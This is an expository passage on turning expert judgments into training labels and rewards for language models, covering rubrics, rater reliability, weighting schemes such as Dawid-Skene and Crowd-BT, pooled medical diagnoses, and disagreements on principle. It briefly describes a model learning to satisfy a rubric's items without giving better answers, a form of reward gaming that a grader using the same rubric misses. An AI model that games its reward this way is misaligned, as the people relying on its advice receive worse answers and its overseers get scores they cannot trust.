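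The difference between human and model rubrics is much smaller in training results than in RubricBench. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, training with physicians' rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for model-written rubrics based on reference answers. A model-written method that appears to be the same scored 37.2% in another of their experiments, so a one-point gap means little. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers gave a similar score of 34.2%.

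Experts can also guide the writing of rubrics without writing each one. In *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), financial experts set general principles for evidence, calculation and scoring. One model then researched and wrote a rubric for each question, and a model from another company checked every source and figure. Three analysts compared these rubrics with expert-written ones for 45 questions, without knowing which was which, and each preferred the generated ones. The analysts worked in-house for the project, so their standards may have been closer to the project's principles. Nobody has yet used these rubrics as a training reward.

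The same project shows that expertise often lies in the details of an item. Simpler methods produced checklists that covered between 47% and 95% of the topics in the experts' items but usually left out the correct figure. The method that ranked answers least like the experts did was among those that covered the most topics. Any plausible number would satisfy an item that asks for "the company's debt ratio", just as a wrong claim about ibuprofen would satisfy "discusses drug interactions".

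Judges can make mistakes even with a good rubric. Most of Zhang and colleagues' judges got at least 15% of pairs wrong when using human rubrics. One rubric required the name of a real quarterback in the National Football League (NFL). The judge noted that neither answer had one, then chose the answer that met four of the five items. Simply adding up the items makes this kind of mistake more likely, because an answer can fail an essential item and still win by meeting enough minor ones. The developer can instead give zero to any answer that fails an essential item.

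### Experts' accounts of their own standards

Experts may not be able to say what they are looking for. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine specialists in language technology and IT who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. The researchers tried to make a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, predict each expert's scores by using model editing, which changes a limited part of a model's stored knowledge. One version used a few of the expert's scores and the expert's professional background. A second version also used the expert's own description of how they scored.

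The description lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. On average, the share of scores the model predicted exactly fell from about 29% to 26%. Even when the model was also given the experts' reasoning about example proposals, its accuracy for eight of the nine was no higher than with their background alone.

Most of these changes were small. The published percentages fit test sets of roughly 40 to 125 scores per expert and, if so, six of the seven falls were only one to three scores. If the description made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as seven to one would still happen about 7% of the time. The researchers collected the descriptions after the scoring, so the experts may have been justifying their scores rather than explaining how they reached them. A technique mostly used to change single facts may also be a poor way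 to teach a small model a set of standards. A larger model that read the descriptions might make better use of them.

The experts' scores also changed over time. When Lin and colleagues asked for some scores again about three months later, only 37.5% were the same, though the others differed by just one point. That percentage could come from as few as eight repeated scores, so it is only a rough guide. Still, no description of an expert's standards could predict scores that the expert wouldn't repeat.

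The study casts more doubt on general statements of an expert's standards than on items written for a particular prompt. Readers need to supply most of the judgment themselves to apply "I reward a realistic market", but very little to apply "states that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril". Gunjal and colleagues found a similar difference in training, where rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of general items, such as whether the answer was concise and correct.

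### What separate ratings miss

Experts who are asked to rate an answer's parts may not judge them separately. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the "halo effect", in which a good overall impression raises a person's ratings on every quality. He had noticed that officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and leadership rose and fell together more closely than seemed plausible. An annotator who likes an answer may likewise rate it highly for accuracy, clarity and tone, and a formula that adds those ratings then just reproduces the overall impression.

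If k ratings with equal variance all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is about as precise as that of

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ratings. Four ratings with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about two independent ones, while four with a correlation of 0.9 are worth only 1.1. But a high correlation isn't always a halo. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study gave ratings for the severity and the likelihood of harm that had a correlation of 0.91, and a harmless answer should score well on both.

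Yes-or-no questions about what an answer contains are less prone to the halo effect than five-point ratings of its qualities. Developers can also ask annotators to rate the parts before giving an overall verdict, as Einhorn did, or assign different parts to different annotators. For example, a lawyer who checks only the citations has less reason to be swayed by the tone.

Some qualities can't be broken down into items. A story can have a vivid setting, a believable hero and a surprising ending and still be dull. Weng and colleagues added a separate overall rating because rating items one at a time can miss how the parts of an answer work together, particularly when all the answers are fairly good. Lin and colleagues' model predicted experts' scores better for technical validity (36%) than for innovativeness (4%), perhaps because it is easier to tell from a proposal's text whether an idea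 would work than whether it is new. But experts can sometimes put the cues behind such judgments into words later, as the neonatal nurses did when Klein's colleagues interviewed them.

Gaps in a rubric matter more when a developer trains on it more heavily. In the ibuprofen example, an answer that gave both warnings among thirty irrelevant ones would score a perfect 1, even though a worried patient might miss the two that mattered. The pharmacist could add a negative item for irrelevant warnings, but the model may then learn another way to score well without being more useful, which a grader using the same rubric won't detect.

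Developers can use experts' overall verdicts to check rubric scores. For example, a developer could show pharmacists pairs of answers, one from early in training and one from late, without the rubric, and ask which they would rather give a patient. If the rubric score has risen but the pharmacists don't prefer the later answers, the model has probably learned to satisfy the rubric's items without giving better advice. The pharmacists' reasons would then suggest which items to add or change.

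## How should the labels of several experts be combined?

Five pharmacists may disagree about which of two answers is better, so a developer needs a way to turn their choices into a training label. Most methods assume that one answer is better and that anyone who picks the other is mistaken. This assumption suits a question about a drug interaction better than a question about values, where people can disagree without anyone being wrong.

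### How many raters does it take?

The simplest method is to average the experts' ratings. If each expert's ratings have reliability r and their errors are independent, the average of k experts has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula separately in 1910. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had single-rater reliabilities between 0.087 and 0.295, depending on what they were rating. If a single rater's reliability is 0.269, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.525, and reaching 0.80 takes about 11 raters. If it is 0.087, reaching 0.80 takes about 42. The first few raters help most. At 0.269, going from one rater to three adds 0.26 to the reliability, while going from nine to eleven adds only 0.03.

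Averaging more raters doesn't remove the mistakes they all make, and anything the raters have in common counts as truth in the formula. Suppose that 20% of the variation in each doctor's ratings reflects the quality of the answers, 10% reflects a shared preference for long answers, and 70% is noise specific to that doctor. If quality and length are unrelated, a single doctor's reliability is 0.30. The average of 100 doctors has a reliability of 0.98, but its correlation with quality is only 0.81, and adding more doctors could not raise it above 0.82.

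Ten equally accurate raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are about as informative as 1.8 raters with independent errors, so two independent raters would do slightly better. Recruiting experts with different training can therefore help more than adding more of the same kind.

### Strict and lenient raters

A developer can correct for differences in strictness between experts before averaging their ratings. When the psychiatrists rated answers for boundaries and disclaimers, the strictest gave an average of 2.13 and the most lenient 3.82. This didn't affect how the answers ranked, because all three psychiatrists rated every answer. But most annotators see only some of the answers, so an answer's average depends partly on who rates it. A typical answer would average about 3.7 from the two most lenient psychiatrists and about 2.8 from the two strictest.

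The usual correction is to subtract each rater's average from their ratings. This works if the developer assigns answers at random, so that every rater sees a similar mix. Otherwise, a rater who got the worst answers would look strict. If the mix varies, a regression can estimate each answer's quality and each rater's strictness together, as long as the raters overlap on enough answers.

Also dividing by each rater's standard deviation stops people who use the whole scale from dominating the average, but it can exaggerate rare ratings from people who use little of it. The strictest psychiatrist gave nearly every answer a 2 for boundaries, so the standard deviation of those ratings was only about half a point. A rare 4 from this psychiatrist would count as about four standard deviations above their average.

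Jafari and colleagues write that larger pools of annotators cannot resolve gaps like the one between 2.13 and 3.82. But if the gap exists only because some experts rate more strictly than others, subtracting the difference can resolve it.

### Should better experts count for more?

Suppose one annotator is right 85% of the time, several others are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the first prefers answer A, the odds that A is better are 0.85 to 0.15, or 5.67 to 1. Each of the others who prefers B gives odds of 2.33 to 1 for B. Independent odds multiply, so two of them give 5.44 to 1, just under the 5.67 for A, and three give 12.7 to 1. The best label is therefore still A if two of the others prefer B, but it is B if three do.

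Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each annotator's vote gets the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the annotator's accuracy.

| Accuracy | Odds of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 85% | 5.67 | 1.73 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |

When the stronger annotator outweighs the other two, the chance that A is better is only 51%, and the two would outweigh an annotator who was right 84% of the time. Equal weights therefore barely reduce accuracy here. A simple majority of the three is right 84.7% of the time, compared with 85% for the weighted vote. But if the other two were right only 55% of the time, the majority would be right 72% of the time and the weighted vote still 85%.

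*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found a similar pattern for spinal X-rays. Pooled readings were more accurate than any group member's when the members were about equally accurate, but less accurate than the best reader's when the members' accuracy differed too much.

The best-known method for setting performance weights comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke, who developed it for risk assessments. Experts answer a set of questions from their field to which the organisers know the answers. For each quantity, such as a failure rate, they give a central estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Cooke's method scores them on how often the true values fall where their estimates and ranges imply they should, and on how narrow their ranges are, then multiplies the two scores to get a weight. Experts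 whose ranges miss the true value too often get no weight.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared the two approaches on 33 of these assessments, using some of the questions with known answers to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33, on a measure that scores ranges for both accuracy and narrowness.

Developers can do something similar by hiding pairs with a known better answer among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) calls these golden questions. Developers need many of them to separate good annotators from fairly good ones. With 20 questions, an annotator who is right 70% of the time will score at least as well as one who is right 85% of the time about one time in six. Golden questions also tend to be factual, because factual pairs are the ones with known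 answers, and a doctor who spots wrong doses may be no better than others at judging tone.

In 2014, Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed ranking judges by past accuracy and taking a plain average of the best five or so. This "select crowd" method needs only a rough ranking, so errors in measuring accuracy do less harm than they would if each judge were weighted by measured accuracy. It also leaves out the weakest judges without relying on the top judge alone.

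### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Golden questions are often unavailable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patients' records, where clinicians disagreed and nobody knew the true answer. In their data, five anaesthetists used a standard form to rate 45 patients' health before surgery on a four-point scale, and one of the five did so three times, several weeks apart (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*).

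Dawid and Skene's algorithm estimates the right answers and each clinician's accuracy when neither is known. It starts with a guess at the answers and counts each clinician's errors against it. It then uses the resulting accuracies to work out the most likely answers, and repeats the two calculations with those answers.

In an invented example, Dr Ito, Dr Shah and Dr Bell each label the same 20 preference pairs. The table groups the pairs by who agreed with whom and gives the estimated chance that Ito's choice was right.

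| Votes | Pairs | At the start | After one iteration | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 11 | 100% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Ito and Shah against Bell | 4 | 100% | 95% | 95.5% |
| Ito and Bell against Shah | 4 | 100% | 95% | 95.5% |
| Shah and Bell against Ito | 1 | 0% | 54% | 65% |

The first iteration goes as follows:

1. Treat the majority's choice as right on every pair.
2. Score each doctor against those choices. Ito agrees with 19 of the 20, or 95%. Shah and Bell agree with 16 each, or 80%.
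3. Turn the accuracies into odds (19 to 1 for Ito and 4 to 1 for each of the others) and recalculate each pair. On the last pair, Ito's 19 competes with 4 × 4 = 16, so Ito's choice has a 19 in 35 chance of being right, or 54%.

The second iteration scores the doctors against these new probabilities instead of the majority's choices. Ito's estimated accuracy rises slightly to 95.5%, the other doctors' accuracy falls to 77%, and the chance that Ito was right on the last pair rises to 65%. The algorithm repeats until the estimates stop changing.

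This example uses a single accuracy for each doctor, which is reasonable for preference pairs in random order. The full model gives each rater a table of error rates, because a doctor may often mistake severe cases for moderate ones but rarely the reverse. The probability that an item belongs to category k is then

$$P(k \mid \text{ratings}) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta_{j,m,y_j}}$$

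Here π_k is how common category k is, y_j is rater j's rating, and θ_{j,k,y_j} is how often rater j gives that rating to items that belong in k.

With little data, the estimates can become too extreme. If the example continued, Ito's estimated accuracy would approach 100%, but 20 pairs are too few to justify that. Pullin and colleagues note that the standard algorithm often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Their version starts with a weak assumption about each rater, as if the rater had already given about eight ratings in each category and 60% of them were correct. This assumption matters less as real ratings accumulate.

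### When the majority shares a mistake

The algorithm relies on the raters making independent mistakes. Suppose instead that Ito is right on all 20 pairs, while Shah and Bell share a false belief about a drug that leads both to choose the wrong answer on eight pairs, making the majority wrong on those eight. Shah and Bell then appear to be right 100% of the time when scored against the majority, and Ito 60%, which is the reverse of the truth. Further iterations would not correct this, and neither would more pairs of the same kind. A developer could discover that Ito is the most accurate rater by verifying the right answer to even a few of the disputed pairs.

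Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, simulated a case in which most annotators were unreliable. Three annotators labelled every question, one correctly 90% of the time and the other two only 10% of the time. A language model trained on the majority's labels answered 43.0% of a set of four-option science questions correctly. The same model trained on labels from Dawid and Skene's method answered 19.4% correctly, which is worse than guessing. The method correctly detected that the annotators differed in quality but gave more weight to the two unreliable ones.

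### Adding annotators to the Bradley-Terry formula

Dawid and Skene's method treats each item separately. A reward model also learns from the connections between pairs, since an annotator who often prefers low-scoring answers may be unreliable even if nobody else saw the same pairs. There are two common ways to add the annotator to the Bradley-Terry formula, both described by Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*. If Δ is the score of A minus the score of B and σ is the logistic function, they are

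$$P_s(A \succ B) = \beta_s\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\beta_s)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

$$P_s(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta_s\,\Delta)$$

In the first, known as Crowd-BT, β_s is the probability that annotator s reports a preference correctly, so 0.5 means random labels. In the second, β_s is the annotator's sensitivity to differences in quality, so 0 means random labels.

The two models make different predictions about easy pairs. In Crowd-BT, an annotator with a β of 0.9 chooses A 86% of the time when A leads by 3 and 90% of the time when it leads by 8. In the second version, an annotator with a β of 0.5 chooses A 82% of the time when it leads by 3 and 98% of the time when it leads by 8. Crowd-BT therefore suits people who sometimes click the wrong button, while the second version suits people who miss small differences but notice large ones. A generalist judging medical answers may not fit either model,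 because they can miss a large difference, such as a dangerous error.

In both versions, developers fit the scores and the annotators' values together, which can make the estimates unstable. Shejole and colleagues say that Crowd-BT needs pairs with known answers to set its starting values. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) stabilizes the estimates by adding an imaginary annotator.

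If β can be negative, the second version can also use the labels of someone who is consistently wrong, by reversing them. But changing the sign of every score and every β leaves all the predictions the same, so the labels alone don't determine whether a higher score means a better response. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, resolve this by assuming that reliable annotators outnumber those who are consistently wrong. In simulations where that was true, their method chose the right sign about 99% of the time. They tested it on control tasks such as moving a simulated robot, not on language models. The assumption is risky for expert labels, because one pharmacist who kept disagreeing with a misinformed majority could have all their labels reversed.

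Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combined the Crowd-BT formula with methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each label, their method calculates the chance that it is correct, given the model's current prediction and the annotator's estimated reliability. If the model gives A an 80% chance of being better and an annotator with a reliability of 70% chooses B, that chance is

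$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.37$$

The label then counts 37% towards B and 63% towards A. Each annotator's new reliability is the average of these chances over all their labels.

Cao and colleagues tried this on MultiPref, the public dataset with labels from 227 annotators, both experts and crowdworkers. They measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's, after correcting for length. This rate was 41.1% for a Llama model, up from 36.7% with ordinary DPO, and 31.8% for a Mistral model, up from 28.8%. But the method produced similar gains on other data, where it treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. So the improvement on MultiPref may have come from discounting odd labels rather than from learning which annotators to trust.

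### One label per item

REALM, Ghiasvand and colleagues' own method, also learns annotators' reliability while training the language model. It works with a fixed list of labels, such as "toxic", "neutral" and "healthy", and doesn't use preference pairs. It assumes that annotator i's label follows the model's prediction with probability β_i and is otherwise a random guess among the K options:

$$P(\text{label} = y) = \beta_i\,P_{\text{model}}(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

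Training adjusts the model and every β_i together. An annotator whose labels the model can't predict gets a low β_i, so those labels have little effect on the model. This works even when each item has only one label, because the model learns from other annotators' labels on similar items. Majority voting and the Dawid-Skene method need several labels for the same item.

The table gives the percentage of test items that a medium-sized model labelled correctly after training on real crowdworkers' labels. "Unweighted" means that every label counted equally.

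| Dataset | One label per item: unweighted | One label: REALM | All labels: unweighted | All: majority | All: Dawid-Skene | All: REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxicity | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

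On personal attacks, REALM did better with one label per item than Dawid and Skene's method did with all the labels. REALM made almost no difference on the emotions dataset, whose annotators were trained and similarly accurate. Its gains on the other datasets are probably larger than a developer should expect, because Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only the best and worst annotators. For personal attacks, they kept 300 of the 4,048 annotators: the 150 who agreed most with the official labels and the 150 who agreed least.

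A simulation with two-option questions about everyday physics gave a more surprising result. Each question had one label, and two of the three annotators chose the wrong option 90% of the time. The largest model was right 26% of the time after ordinary training and 76% with REALM, close to the 78% it reached with perfect labels. The labels alone cannot explain this, since most were wrong and the two bad annotators' labels largely fitted the same wrong pattern. The model could probably answer many of the questions correctly before this training, which helped REALM identify the good annotator. REALM would not have this help with a model that started out making the same mistakes as the majority.

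REALM estimated annotators' reliability poorly on questions with two options, the format of preference pairs. Under its formula, an annotator who answers 90% of such questions correctly has a reliability (β) of 0.8. When the other two annotators were wrong 90% of the time, REALM estimated this annotator's β at only 0.28.

### Pooling diagnoses

Pooling can be tested directly in medicine, because many cases have a known diagnosis. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, used 1,572 teaching cases from an online platform where doctors and medical students work alone and submit ranked lists of diagnoses. The researchers gave each person's first diagnosis a weight of 1, the second ½ and the third ⅓, then added up each diagnosis's weights across the group. They counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis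 was among the top three.

Individuals were right 62.5% of the time and groups of nine 85.6%. Specialists working on cases in their own field were right 66.3% of the time, and pairs of doctors from other fields 77.7%. There were only 54 specialists, but the comparison suggests that a second independent opinion can improve accuracy more than a matching specialty.

Part of a pair's advantage comes from combining two lists, which makes the right diagnosis more likely to be in the top three. Two annotators choosing between A and B don't get this benefit, because any disagreement is a tie. But larger groups did better even when each person gave one diagnosis and only the group's first choice counted, with groups of nine beating individuals by 19.7 percentage points. The right diagnosis can win without a majority because wrong diagnoses are usually scattered among many possibilities, whereas in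 a preference pair all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

The exact weights again mattered little. A steeper drop in weight for lower-ranked diagnoses changed the accuracy of groups of nine from 85.6% to 85.8%. But ignoring the rankings lowered the accuracy of the group's first choice from 70.3% to 62.3%.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) added five AI models to groups of doctors on the same platform, using 2,133 cases. They weighted each model by its accuracy on a separate set of cases, but gave all the doctors the same weight because many had diagnosed too few cases for a reliable individual score.

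Together, the five models did better than 85% of the doctors. Adding a single doctor still improved every model's accuracy, even though most models were more accurate than the average doctor. This happened because doctors and models made different mistakes. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model, and a group of five doctors did so 55% to 65% of the time. The models agreed more with one another than with the doctors, especially when they were wrong, so five models provided less information than five independent opinions would have.

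The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and doctors may add less to newer ones. The platform's editors also choose instructive cases, so Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper limit on what pooling would achieve in a clinic.

### Pooling or discussion?

The members of all these groups never spoke to each other; their answers were only combined by calculation. Keeping people apart stops mistakes from spreading, but it also stops useful facts from spreading. If only one pharmacist out of five knows that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril, a vote will go four to one against the correct warning. A short conversation could lead all five to support the warning. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a review of 15 studies, reports that groups of doctors diagnosed more accurately when they had complete information, and when someone prompted them to share all they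 knew before deciding.

Experts can record their own judgments first and exchange reasons afterwards. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and an AI model each assessed a case separately. The AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on each point. Clinicians scored 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI went first, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but the difference from the combined scores was not statistically significant.

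An earlier trial only gave doctors access to an AI model, and this helped much less. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors in the 2024 trial scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. The trials used different models and cases, so the structured exchange may not explain the whole difference. Neither trial found that clinicians improved on the AI's own answer, but a weighted pool of separate answers did improve on it in Zöller and colleagues' study.

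Adjudication is cheaper than discussing every pair. Two annotators label each pair separately, and a senior expert decides the pairs on which they disagree. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs and are right about 94% of those. If the adjudicator is right on 90% of the rest, overall accuracy is 93%, compared with 90% if an equally accurate third annotator cast the deciding vote. The adjudicator can also read the annotators' reasons, and so can base the label on a fact that only one of them knew.

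The adjudicator never sees the pairs on which both annotators made the same mistake. If the annotators' errors are independent, these are 4% of all pairs, but annotators who share a false belief will produce many more. A developer can estimate how many by also sending the adjudicator a random sample of the pairs on which the annotators agreed.

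## What should be done when experts disagree on principle?

Two psychiatrists who know the same facts may disagree about whether a chatbot should remind a distressed user that it isn't a therapist if the reminder might end the conversation, because one cares most about avoiding harm and the other about keeping the person talking. Since they disagree about what makes an answer good, a third expert can take sides but can't show that either has made an error. By contrast, an adjudicator can settle a factual disagreement, such as whether ibuprofen weakens lisinopril, by looking up the answer.

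Most disputes mix error, taste and principle. *Diverging Preferences* sorted a sample of disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Annotators disagreed about length in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and about how to read an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than careless labelling. That is plausible, but they agreed only moderately with one another about the causes (kappa 0.59 and 0.58), and some of these preferences, such as a liking for short answers, are matters of taste rather than principle.

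### Telling a principle from an error

A developer can begin by asking experts to judge some answers twice, several weeks apart. An expert who holds a principle should usually reach the same verdict both times. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that this check is especially useful on subjective tasks, where nobody expects raters to agree with one another.

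Many judgments change when the same person repeats them. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored a simple exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. They judged that 25 of the 44 cases had no real opinion behind them, 14 were opinions formed on the spot, 4 were slips in doing the task, and one was a genuine view still settling. In a second dataset, when the same person rated two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

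Passing the test doesn't prove that an expert disagrees on principle. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent while answering different questions, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that no consistency check will reveal this. Clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

The developer needs the experts' reasons as well as their choices. Reasons that cite facts can be checked, but not those that cite priorities. People often invent reasons after they choose, so it is safer to test whether the stated principle predicts new choices. If a psychiatrist says that reminders about the limits of AI matter most, the developer can write pairs of replies that differ only in whether they include the reminder and see which the psychiatrist picks.

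The developer can supply missing facts and ask again. Suppose one psychiatrist approves a reply that suggests a walk and a call to a friend, while another insists on a helpline number. The developer tells both that the user has attempted suicide before. If both now want the number, they had probably been imagining different users. If they still disagree, and each can state the other's view correctly, the dispute is more likely to be about principle.

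Some projects rely on a weaker test. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot samples to find and fix unclear guidelines, then treated the remaining disagreement as meaningful. Its evidence is that five annotators all gave different labels only about 1% of the time. But a rule with two possible readings would split annotators into two groups, not five, so this figure doesn't rule out ambiguous guidelines.

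### What is a label for?

How to handle a disagreement on principle depends on why the developer consulted the experts. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles.

- *Extension.* The annotator judges as the developer would, in cases the developer has no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers took this view in 2022 when they wrote that they were aligning a model "to our preferences". They generally rejected applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.
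- *Evidence.* The annotator gives the developer a reason to believe something. It may concern a fact, such as a safe dose, or a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive.
- *Authority.* The annotators' choice counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature".

| Role | Whom to choose | What disagreement means | How to combine labels |
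|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Someone has misread the developer's wishes | Majority, which the developer may overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Someone is wrong | Majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | The community is divided | Keep the share of votes on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | The group has a dispute to settle fairly | Usually majority vote, perhaps with protection for minorities |

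A pharmacist's degree is a good reason to believe what the pharmacist says about ibuprofen, but it doesn't entitle the pharmacist to decide how cautious a chatbot should be. Coyne argues that when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, annotators can't supply evidence about the right answer. That leaves two possible roles for them, applying the developer's judgment (extension) or deciding on the public's behalf (authority). Three psychiatrists recruited by a research team don't represent the public, so on this account they don't have that authority. They can explain the likely consequences of each option, but the developer or some representative body has to choose.

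Developers often mix the roles in ways that defeat their purpose. Annotators can't represent the public if the developer drops those who disagree with the company. A developer may also announce that experts set the standard while keeping the power to overrule them. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", because the developer seems to shift the blame for harmful answers to the experts without giving up control.

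Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for each quality of an answer. For the question about ibuprofen and lisinopril, pharmacists would supply evidence on the drug interaction, and the developer's style guide would govern the tone. The proposal does not specify how much weight tone should get relative to accuracy. Coyne replies that any method that trains on a single reward has to set such weights, and that the developer can ask which of the three roles should set them.

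### An average that is nobody's first choice

Suppose two psychiatrists score three replies to someone in distress. Reply X is warm and keeps the conversation going. Reply Y says at once that it comes from an AI and gives a helpline number. Reply Z does some of each.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert one | 5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Expert two | 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |

Averaging selects Z, which is neither expert's first choice, but there is a good case that this is fair. Both experts do better with Z than with a coin toss between X and Y, which would give each an expected score of 3. Neither has to accept a reply they consider terrible, and neither has a better claim than the other to get their way. Laws and treaties often contain terms that none of the parties would have written alone.

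The case against averaging is that no theory of care recommends Z. Expert one thinks warmth works because it keeps the person talking, and expert two thinks a prompt referral works because it gets the person to a professional. A reply that does half of each may achieve neither aim. Two doctors who favour different drugs wouldn't normally settle on half a dose of each. Jafari and colleagues add that averaging is itself a policy choice, though one nobody has explicitly made, because it determines which mistakes the system makes and who suffers from them.

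The result also depends on small differences in how people use the scale. If both experts had given Z a 2.5 instead of a 3.5, neither expert's ranking would change, but Z would come last overall.

Training on preference pairs gives yet another result. With one expert on each side, every comparison among X, Y and Z is a tie, so a Bradley-Terry reward model would give all three the same score. If six of ten experts share expert one's scores and four share expert two's, Z still has the highest average, 3.5 against 3.4 for X and 2.6 for Y. But X beats each of the others by six votes to four, so the reward model would score X highest. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result that explains this. When groups with different preferences label the same data, Bradley-Terry training acts like a Borda count, a voting method that counts how many rivals each voter ranks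 below an option and ignores how much the voter prefers it.

No formula can determine whether Z is a good compromise, so the developer could show Z to both experts and ask whether they would be content for a patient to receive it. If both say yes, the developer can defend Z on grounds that each side accepts. If either says no, the developer should choose between X and Y and explain the choice.

### Keeping the disagreement in the reward model

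Ordinary reward models' scores barely reflect disputes like this one. *Diverging Preferences* tested whether the gap between two answers' scores was smaller when annotators disagreed. When a disputed pair of answers was compared with a pair annotators agreed on, the disputed pair had the smaller gap in a Bradley-Terry model's scores 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing.

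The researchers then trained a model to predict both an average score for each answer and how widely annotators' scores would vary. It identified the disputed pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted annotators' preferences as accurately as before. Another version, which predicted the distribution of annotators' ratings from 1 to 5, identified the disputed pair 65% of the time on HelpSteer2, but its accuracy on preferences fell from 68% to 66%. These are improvements, though both models still miss many disputes.

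An average and a spread can't show whether experts form two camps or are scattered evenly. Wang, He and colleagues use a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and gradually refines them into plausible scores. Repeating this many times produces a distribution that can have several peaks, and they found more peaks where human raters disagreed more. But for ordinary training they average the scores into a single number, which no longer shows the camps. They also tried a cautious score, which is lower for answers with uncertain ratings. In the example, subtracting one standard deviation from each average would lower X and Y from 3 to 1 and leave Z at 3.5, favouring the compromise even more strongly than averaging does.

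A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each school of thought. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) groups annotators with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. In its tests, a single reward model served a minority group poorly, while MaxMin-RLHF kept a high win rate. But in *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF performed poorly when the worst-off group was a minority. Their method learns what the groups have in common instead of treating each one separately, and improved win rates by up to 20%. Performance on small groups matters for expert panels, which may include only one or two members of a given school.

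Protecting the worst-off group also requires a common scale. In a Bradley-Terry model, only the differences between scores are meaningful, so the scores alone can't show which group is worst off. Raw ratings don't solve the problem, because the strictest group will look worst off on almost everything. The ratings of the strictest psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study would then largely determine the training.

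Jury learning makes the choice of groups explicit. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed it in 2022 for judging whether online comments are toxic. Their model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a comment. The developer specifies a jury, for example four psychiatrists from each of three schools, and the model predicts its verdict. The developer can change the jury without collecting new labels.

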